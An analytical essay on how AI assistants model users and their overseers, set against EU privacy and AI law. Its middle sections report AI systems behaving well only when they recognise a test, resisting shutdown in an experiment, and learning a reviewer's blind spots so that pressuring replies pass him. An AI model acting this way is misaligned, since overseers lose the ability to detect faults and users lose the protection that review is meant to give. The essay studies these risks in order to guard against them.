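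This worry assumes that a computation can have experiences. Many philosophers accept this because they think a mind depends on how its parts interact and not on what they are made of. Others think experience requires a living body or some particular physical process. The worry also assumes that a predictive model would reproduce whatever makes people conscious, when the model might only describe it. A system may be able to forecast fear without being afraid, just as a bank can forecast a bankruptcy without going bankrupt. But if fear consists of a certain pattern of processing, a model that predicted fear by running the same pattern would be afraid.

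How accurately a system predicts someone doesn't settle whether the system is conscious. A file noting that someone "avoids conflict" feels nothing, and neither does a rule that averages other people's answers, even though such a rule predicted people better than language-model twins did. A vast lookup table could predict a person perfectly without processing anything the way a mind does, while a detailed simulation might get many of that person's choices wrong and still be conscious. A digital twin run on a language model is harder to classify, because researchers don't know whether such models can have experiences, or whether answering as a particular person would make any difference.

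Arbital's proposal would require a *nonperson predicate*, a test that approves a computation only if it is definitely not a person. The test would need to have no loopholes and still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to work, and nobody has such a test. For ordinary assistants, this is a reason to avoid simulating suffering in more detail than a task needs, but a weak reason to forbid notes about ordinary facts such as when someone gets paid.

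### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that human models carry risks but thought that avoiding them was the wrong approach. He mainly objected that useful systems need to know what people want. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can rule out half the things a system might do, so 20 such facts could single out one plan from about a million (2^20). A system with enough of these facts to be really useful would understand people well, which brings back the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

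Kumar and Garrabrant had already listed several difficulties of this kind. A system can hardly design a transit network without modelling its passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever set them. Instructions that don't refer to human wishes usually omit something people care about. They concluded that developers should choose early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all.

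Shah goes further, arguing that many safety methods seem to work without human models only because their defenders ask whether a system is safe, not whether it is also useful. Locking a system in a sealed computer is one example. Giving up human models would therefore make sense only if developers could accept building less capable systems. They could do so if countries coordinated very closely, or if one developer was so far ahead that it had no competitors to fear. He thinks the second is particularly unlikely and has no strong view about the first.

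Another reply concerns oversight. People can train a system by judging only its results or by also judging how it reached them. A system trained to solve equations may learn little about its trainers if they judge only its answers. If they also tell it which steps they find sensible or suspicious, it learns how they think. In a later discussion, Shah and Garrabrant agreed about this effect but drew different conclusions. Shah thought that supervising a system's reasoning could make it much safer, so it would be a mistake to give up that supervision to keep the system ignorant of people. Garrabrant was more pessimistic about supervision. He thought the two approaches carried different risks and that researchers should explore both, particularly the one that few people were working on.

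Shah also doubted that an AI system would stay ignorant of people. A moderately capable system that knew nothing about people would probably be unable to deceive them. But a far more capable one with goals of its own might seek resources, notice that people control them, and quickly learn what it needed to know.

These are mostly judgements about strategy, and neither side had experiments to settle them. But Shah's point about usefulness is convincing for assistants. The bookkeeper couldn't get a softer letter from a system that couldn't predict how her manager might read it. His argument has less force against the proposal in science and engineering. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful without modelling anybody's mind. He and Garrabrant both favoured steering AI towards such tasks and away from ones like sales and marketing.

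### What remains for systems trained on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated environment. Today's assistants are trained on vast amounts of human writing, and Holmov and colleagues found implicit user models even in small ones. Developers can't follow the original proposal with these systems, because the systems start learning about people long before anyone uses them.

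A narrower version of the proposal is still defensible, because a model can know about people in general without knowing about a particular overseer. A language model has read a great deal about what reviewers dislike, but it doesn't have to be given this reviewer's last 5,000 verdicts, his working hours or the list of cases he missed. Withholding these would leave the assistant just as able to help the bookkeeper. It would also preserve some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, since the assistant would know less about where the reviewer's judgement fails.

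How much it would preserve is unknown. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal data added only about 5% to the effect of a conversation, because the models were already persuasive without such data. Information about a reviewer might likewise add little to an assistant's ability to get replies past him. If most reviewers overlook the same kinds of pressure, an assistant could exploit this without knowing anything about the individual reviewer. Companies could test this by comparing how well a model predicts a reviewer's verdicts with and without access to his earlier ones.

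### Models that recognise tests

An assistant can also undermine a check by recognising that it is being checked. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked leading models whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. The models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. AI developers have since reported models saying during safety tests that they seemed to be being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a panel of experts, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

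Recognising a test isn't misconduct, and a model that mentions its suspicion is helping the testers. The problem arises if the model changes its behaviour because it suspects a test. Suppose a company runs 100 tests and finds nothing wrong, but the model recognised 70 of them and behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it treats ordinary users. If it would pressure 5% of those users, 30 tests would have a 21% chance of missing this entirely (0.95^30), compared with less than 1% for 100 tests. The company can't discount the recognised tests unless it knows which ones they were.

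A model doesn't need to know anything about individual testers to do this. It may have learned only that tests tend to be neater or more dramatic than real requests. Withholding the reviewer's history would therefore not help. More realistic tests would help, as would checking samples of real conversations, provided that users' privacy is protected.

### Understanding what an overseer means

Keeping AI systems as ignorant of their overseers as possible would be a mistake. An assistant whose operator tells it to "keep it brief" has to judge whether the operator would still want brevity if a user asked about a dangerous drug interaction. An assistant that misunderstands its overseer can also appear to be defying them.

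Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to their shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then tried clearer versions on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained either how the models should allow the shutdown or why it was happening.

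Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, since the researchers had also asked the models to finish the problems. These models are no longer the most capable, and we can learn little from a maths exercise about shutdown when much is at stake. But the results suggest that overseers can sometimes gain more control by telling a system more about what they want and why.

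The reviewer has the same reason to explain himself, because an assistant that knows why he objects to "are you sure?" can recognise the same pressure in the sympathetic paragraph. But his explanation also makes him easier to predict, so the company should have someone else check the results. One reviewer could explain his objections fully, while a second read the replies and kept his own verdicts out of the assistant's memory and training. The second reviewer would gradually become less independent, because each time the developers fixed a fault he had found, the assistant would reflect a little more of his judgement. The company would have to replace him from time to time.

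## How limits on modelling are set in law and design

Laws and company policies restrict particular steps, such as inferring a fact about a person, storing it, using it for a new purpose or acting on it without asking. They seldom restrict how accurate a model of a person may be, so most of these limits apply to today's partial models and would apply in the same way to a complete one.

In Europe the broadest limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that national governments agreed on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026. But Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could proceed. The existing text therefore still applied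 in December.

### Which attributes a system may infer

The GDPR allows companies to draw conclusions about people if they have a legal basis. Its *General provisions* define *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation, health or behaviour. An assistant that concludes from the bookkeeper's payday that she is short of money is profiling her. The company's legal basis could be her consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. The law gives no special protection to information about low savings.

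The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company usually needs explicit consent to process such data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal such facts only indirectly. In that case, a Lithuanian official had to publish a declaration naming his partner, which could reveal his sexual orientation.

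That ruling closes an obvious loophole, but it is hard to apply to a language model. A user's third request for softer wording might be a sign of an anxiety disorder, or it might mean nothing. If health data includes every message that could reveal something about a user's health, it includes nearly all of the user's messages. A rule limited to deliberate conclusions would not cover an implicit user model, because nobody at the company ever wrote the conclusion down.

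Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions from the content of written text. This ban would stop the bookkeeper's employer from using a webcam to detect that she dreads her manager, but it would not stop a workplace assistant from inferring the same thing from her emails.

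Recent laws on brain data have a similar gap. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Colorado, California and Connecticut have since added neural data to the sensitive data that their privacy laws protect. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A company that sells a headband for detecting fear from brain activity therefore has to follow the neural data rules, but a company whose chatbot infers fear from phrasing does not. If the objection is to learning what is in a person's mind without her permission, it makes little sense for the rule to depend on how the information was obtained.

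Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more general limit in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and to predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person it describes could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

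If the company wanted its assistant to infer users' savings from their writing and adjust its career advice accordingly, the company could probably explain why savings are relevant, since they affect when someone can afford to resign. It would have more trouble showing that a preference for softer wording is an acceptable basis for the inference. It might also fail to show that the inference is reliable, since the models Kaneko and colleagues tested often guessed wrong.

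This remains a proposal, and it suits a credit agency better than a chat assistant. A credit agency calculates a few scores, whereas an assistant may form dozens of passing impressions in a single conversation, too many for anyone to justify each one beforehand. A company could still justify a kind of inference as a whole, for instance by testing how often its assistant is right about users' finances before letting those guesses influence its advice.

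Developers have set some limits of their own. In its constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive signs. Such an instruction can change what the model does with a guess, but the guess may still be present in its activations.

### What a company may store, and for how long

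Under the GDPR, a company may keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. The law doesn't specify how long that is. In *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, warns companies against keeping vast quantities of data just because their systems allow it, and adds that the more data they keep, the harder it is to keep them accurate and up to date.

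A shop can tell fairly easily when it no longer needs a customer's address, but almost any fact might one day be useful to a general assistant, so a company can describe its purpose as "personalisation" and keep everything. A workable limit would tie each note to a task and give it an expiry date. The assistant could delete the bookkeeper's payday once she had sent her letter, and ask before keeping anything about her savings.

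Users can also ask a company to erase their data. Erasing the note "avoids conflict" keeps it from leaking, though the assistant can draw the same conclusion again.

The proposed changes could weaken the storage rules for some profiles. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add a provision on *pseudonymisation*, the replacement of names with codes. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the privacy group noyb, reports that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR. If noyb is right, a company could file the bookkeeper's profile under a number and argue that nobody had a right to have it deleted. The two accounts conflict, and the GDPR's coverage of her profile may depend on whether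 the company can still connect the number to her, as it must to personalise her replies.

### What a company may use the model for

The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for specific purposes and not to use the data later in incompatible ways. The bookkeeper mentioned payday to explain a date in a letter. Using it to choose her last day at work is clearly compatible with that purpose, but using it to time loan adverts to her probably isn't. This limit matches how people share information with friends, but how much it protects her depends on how narrowly the company defined the purpose in the terms it asked her to accept.

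A user can object to profiling that a company bases on its legitimate interests. The Council's position would make such interests easier to claim. According to The Paypers, a new Article 88bis would presume that companies that use or train AI have an overriding legitimate interest, and would not require them to get consent. Max Schrems, a lawyer and activist who campaigns against the change, argues that it could make personalised advertising lawful without consent if companies used AI to do it. Users would still have the right to object, according to Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage*, but they could use it only if they knew about the profiling.

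Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on manipulation also requires that the technique appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

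The message sent at midnight to a worker worried about rent might meet some of these conditions, because it hid her unused leave, a fact that could change her decision. But the company could argue that losing 11 days' pay is not significant harm, and that she might have stayed anyway. Lawyers could also debate whether a tactic that a model learned from user ratings is "purposefully" manipulative, though the Act covers practices that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might not help her either. Poverty can count as an economic situation, but the Act does not list fear of confrontation or a readiness to believe whatever an assistant says. The ban would protect the simulated users whom Williams and Carroll's models singled out only if their weakness fit one of the Act's categories.

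China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, target chatbots that offer company and emotional support. A draft published in December 2025 barred providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. The draft would therefore have required emotional inference, which the EU forbids in some settings. The difference is partly due to the setting, since a lonely person talking to a chatbot at home needs different protection from an employee monitored by her manager. A general ban on emotional inference would be too broad because providers need it to detect distress, though they can also use it to identify when a user is easiest to influence.

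Developers' own rules on manipulation cover some cases that the law misses, because they don't require significant harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. The constitution adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. In the 2025 version, personalisation may not override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule in the document.

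The soothing reply that earned high ratings and kept the bookkeeper chatting comes from the company's choice of score, so a ban on the assistant's own agenda does not obviously cover it. The Model Spec's separate rule against sycophancy fits better. But if a company writes such a rule and then trains on ratings, the two push the model's behaviour in different directions, and users cannot independently check which has had more effect. The company can also change its rules whenever it likes.

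### Who may see and correct the model

People in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. Inferences are harder to correct than facts such as addresses. A person can send a utility bill to show that an address is wrong, but has no comparable evidence against the inference that they avoid conflict. The company may also reply that the inference is its opinion and not a fact.

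Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that Europe's courts have given people too little control over such conclusions. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the Court of Justice held that applicants could see the data about themselves in a case file but had no right to the official's legal analysis. In 2017 the Court took a wider view and accepted that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. That makes it more likely that an assistant's stored conclusions are personal data too, although seeing an assessment is less useful than being able to challenge the reasoning behind it.

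In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to show people how a chatbot models them. They trained detectors to read the implicit user model of a small open chatbot and displayed the results beside the conversation. The dashboard showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with its confidence in each. Users could change an estimate and see how the next reply changed. The nineteen people who tried it generally valued seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. Some were uneasy to learn that the chatbot was modelling them in this way.

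The study shows that the idea can work, but the display covered only four attributes and depended on the accuracy of its detectors. Later results from Holmov and colleagues suggest that such detectors can miss much of what a model infers, and that editing one estimate can change others, so a dashboard would also have to show the bookkeeper those changes.

Another approach is to build a system that must base its predictions on estimates people can read and change. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this for simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 places. Their system estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs about which places are open, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the path walked so far. When the researchers changed a pedestrian's estimated preferences, the predicted destinations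 shifted towards matching places. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, its predicted likelihood as a destination fell, though the effect was less straightforward.

In a design like this, a correction changes the prediction, not just the stored profile. The design has two weaknesses when used with real people. First, the system also sees the person's current path, so its predictions could still draw on behaviour after someone has corrected the belief estimate. Similarly, an assistant told that the bookkeeper isn't afraid of her manager could keep reacting to the hesitation in her messages. Second, Doering and colleagues could check their estimates only because they had programmed the pedestrians' beliefs themselves. Records of real behaviour carry no labels for what people believed, so a system's supposed estimate of someone's beliefs may be only something that correlates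 with their behaviour.

Explaining an inference about a user can also reveal her private information to other people. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, held 13 design sessions with 26 people who build AI products in the US. Each session paired someone with an engineering background and someone with a design background to redesign an assistant that had misread someone. In one scenario, an assistant plans a holiday for three friends. Two agree enthusiastically, Lily says nothing, and the assistant books everything. One pair had the assistant infer from Lily's medical information that the trip would be hard for her and suggest a different plan. They realised that the assistant could not explain the suggestion without telling her friends about her health. One participant concluded that it would have to invent another reason.

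The assistant could avoid lying by asking each friend privately whether the plan suits them before proposing anything to the group. But the rule "be transparent" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Here, Lily should be able to see what the assistant has inferred about her, and her friends should not.

Keeping the profile hidden from her friends may not be enough. Li and colleagues found in September 2026 that outsiders can infer information in a hidden user model from an assistant's personalised behaviour, without access to the stored records. Encryption and access controls therefore may not keep the profile's contents private. For example, the bookkeeper's assistant might arrange her last day with her employer's scheduling software. If it turns down every date before the 28th and offers to give up something else in return, the employer may guess that she can't manage without that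 month's pay. To protect her, the assistant would have to leave her finances out of its dealings with the employer or ask whether she minds revealing them, and a company that promises only to keep profiles secret hasn't committed to doing either.

### How confidently a system may act

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the company must still provide safeguards, which may include a right to have a human step in.

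Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out the dispute in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. The difference matters because few people will object to a decision they don't know a machine made. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. It also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By that reasoning, companies can't avoid Article 22 by having one company make the prediction and another act on it.

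The European Commission proposed rewriting the rule in Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, noted that an early Council draft seemed to have dropped the change. The UK has already replaced the article in its own law with a section on *Automated individual decision-making*, which generally allows such decisions if there are safeguards and is strictest where they rely on sensitive data.

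Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a bank that automatically refuses a loan, but it hardly applies to an assistant that drafts a letter for a bookkeeper, because the assistant only chooses what to mention and she makes the decisions. Yet over a year, those choices could affect her life more than one refused loan, even if no single reply is significant enough to trigger the rule.

Design can limit a system's confidence in these smaller cases. Gena proposes keeping several hypotheses about a person's state of mind, with a confidence for each, and letting users see what the system has inferred and why, and contest it. Suppose the assistant estimates a 45% chance that the bookkeeper dreads her manager, a 30% chance that she doesn't want to leave, and a 25% chance that she has misunderstood her contract. An ordinary profile might store only the most likely explanation, "dreads manager", even though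 it is more likely to be false than true. Keeping all three gives the assistant a reason to ask her.

Gena has not tested the framework on users. A system can also attach precise percentages to badly calibrated guesses, which would make them look more trustworthy. The right to contest these guesses helps only people who use it, and participants in Kaneko and colleagues' pilot seldom corrected the assistant. A cautious system should therefore not treat silence as agreement, as the holiday assistant did with Lily.

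The practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study reached a similar view without being asked for a rule. Most of their designs had the AI suggest something or ask for confirmation instead of acting. All three pairs who worked on the holiday scenario had the assistant propose new dates or plans. In a scenario about a cooking robot that interrupts a date, one pair replaced its intervention with a quiet chime, which the cook could ignore or answer by calling for help. Several participants said that suggestions keep the system out of states it can't recover from.

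The same designs collected a great deal of data. Participants proposed cameras at home, heart-rate readings, private messages and photo albums, and typically combined two to five kinds of source. One participant found her own group's design frightening because it gave users no way to tell the AI when to stop. The designs show that a system can monitor people very intrusively and still end with a polite question, though they don't show what companies intend to build, because the researchers had told participants to ignore practical constraints. Wang and colleagues suggest using cues a product already receives. For example, a phone that someone keeps shaking could ask whether she needs help, and learn from her answer.

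### The resignation letter under these limits

A well-designed assistant could help the bookkeeper with very little of this modelling. It can use her payday to choose a date, because she mentioned it for that reason. It doesn't need to decide whether she is afraid, reluctant or mistaken, because some help is useful in all three cases. It can write the softer draft, check that the draft still clearly gives notice, and tell her about the notice period in her contract and the payment for unused leave. It can then ask whether anything is making the letter difficult to send. Her answer would be better evidence than her phrasing, and if she doesn't give one, the assistant can drop the subject and store nothing about it. It should not send the letter until she tells it to.

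Little of this is clearly a legal duty. The ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply because the assistant reads her text, not her face. The assistant makes no decision that Article 22 of the GDPR covers, and a manipulative reply might not cause harm serious enough for the AI Act. Her best legal protection is the GDPR's limits on what her data can be used for and how long it can be kept. She could complain to the regulator where she lives or works, or claim compensation for any damage. According to the GDPR's recitals on EUR-Lex, she can also ask a non-profit organisation to complain for her, and member states may let such groups act without being asked. Group action matters when a company does a small wrong to a million people, none of whom has enough at stake to bring a case or knows that they could.

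The AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems would not fill the gap soon. Clubic reports that they will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the business group EACCNY notes. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the bookkeeper still wouldn't learn what the system has concluded about her.

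### Which limits carry over to overseers

Privacy law also protects the reviewer who checks for pressure on users, mainly as an employee. The GDPR lets member states and collective agreements set specific rules for employees' data. Access requests can also help him. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) mentions Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights at work. Turki also reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposed GDPR changes would weaken employees' protection.

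These rules protect him from his employer but do much less to keep his judgement independent of the assistant. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work wouldn't prevent the assistant from learning that he flags more replies when he is tired. The Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, and the assistant could learn the pattern from the times of his verdicts, without biometric data. His consent doesn't solve the problem either, since users rely on his judgement and have not agreed to let the assistant learn how to get around it.

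Limits on storage also apply to records about the reviewer, but they have to protect those records from a different party. The bookkeeper's assistant needs some of her history, and the company's other departments should not have it. The company needs a full record of the reviewer's verdicts to check his work, but the assistant should see as little of it as possible. This record should not have an expiry date, because investigators may need old verdicts to find out when a fault began.

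An overseer also benefits from the right to see and correct a model of him. If the company can predict which kinds of pressure he overlooks, it should show him so that he can read more carefully. But he should not correct the prediction in a conversation with the assistant, because each correction would teach the assistant more about his standards. A separate team could give him the analysis and keep his response out of the assistant's training.

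Limits on acting on predictions should be strictest when the predictions are about overseers. An assistant that is 95% sure which train the bookkeeper wants may reasonably book it. But even if it is 99% sure that the reviewer would approve a reply, it should not record the reply as approved, because a system's own prediction of a verdict can't serve as a check on that system.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the main safeguard for someone facing an automated decision is that a human can step in and reconsider it. If the system has learned which explanations persuade that reviewer, he may approve its decisions while believing he has examined them. The company could then show that a person was involved every time, even though the applicant had lost the protection the review was meant to provide.
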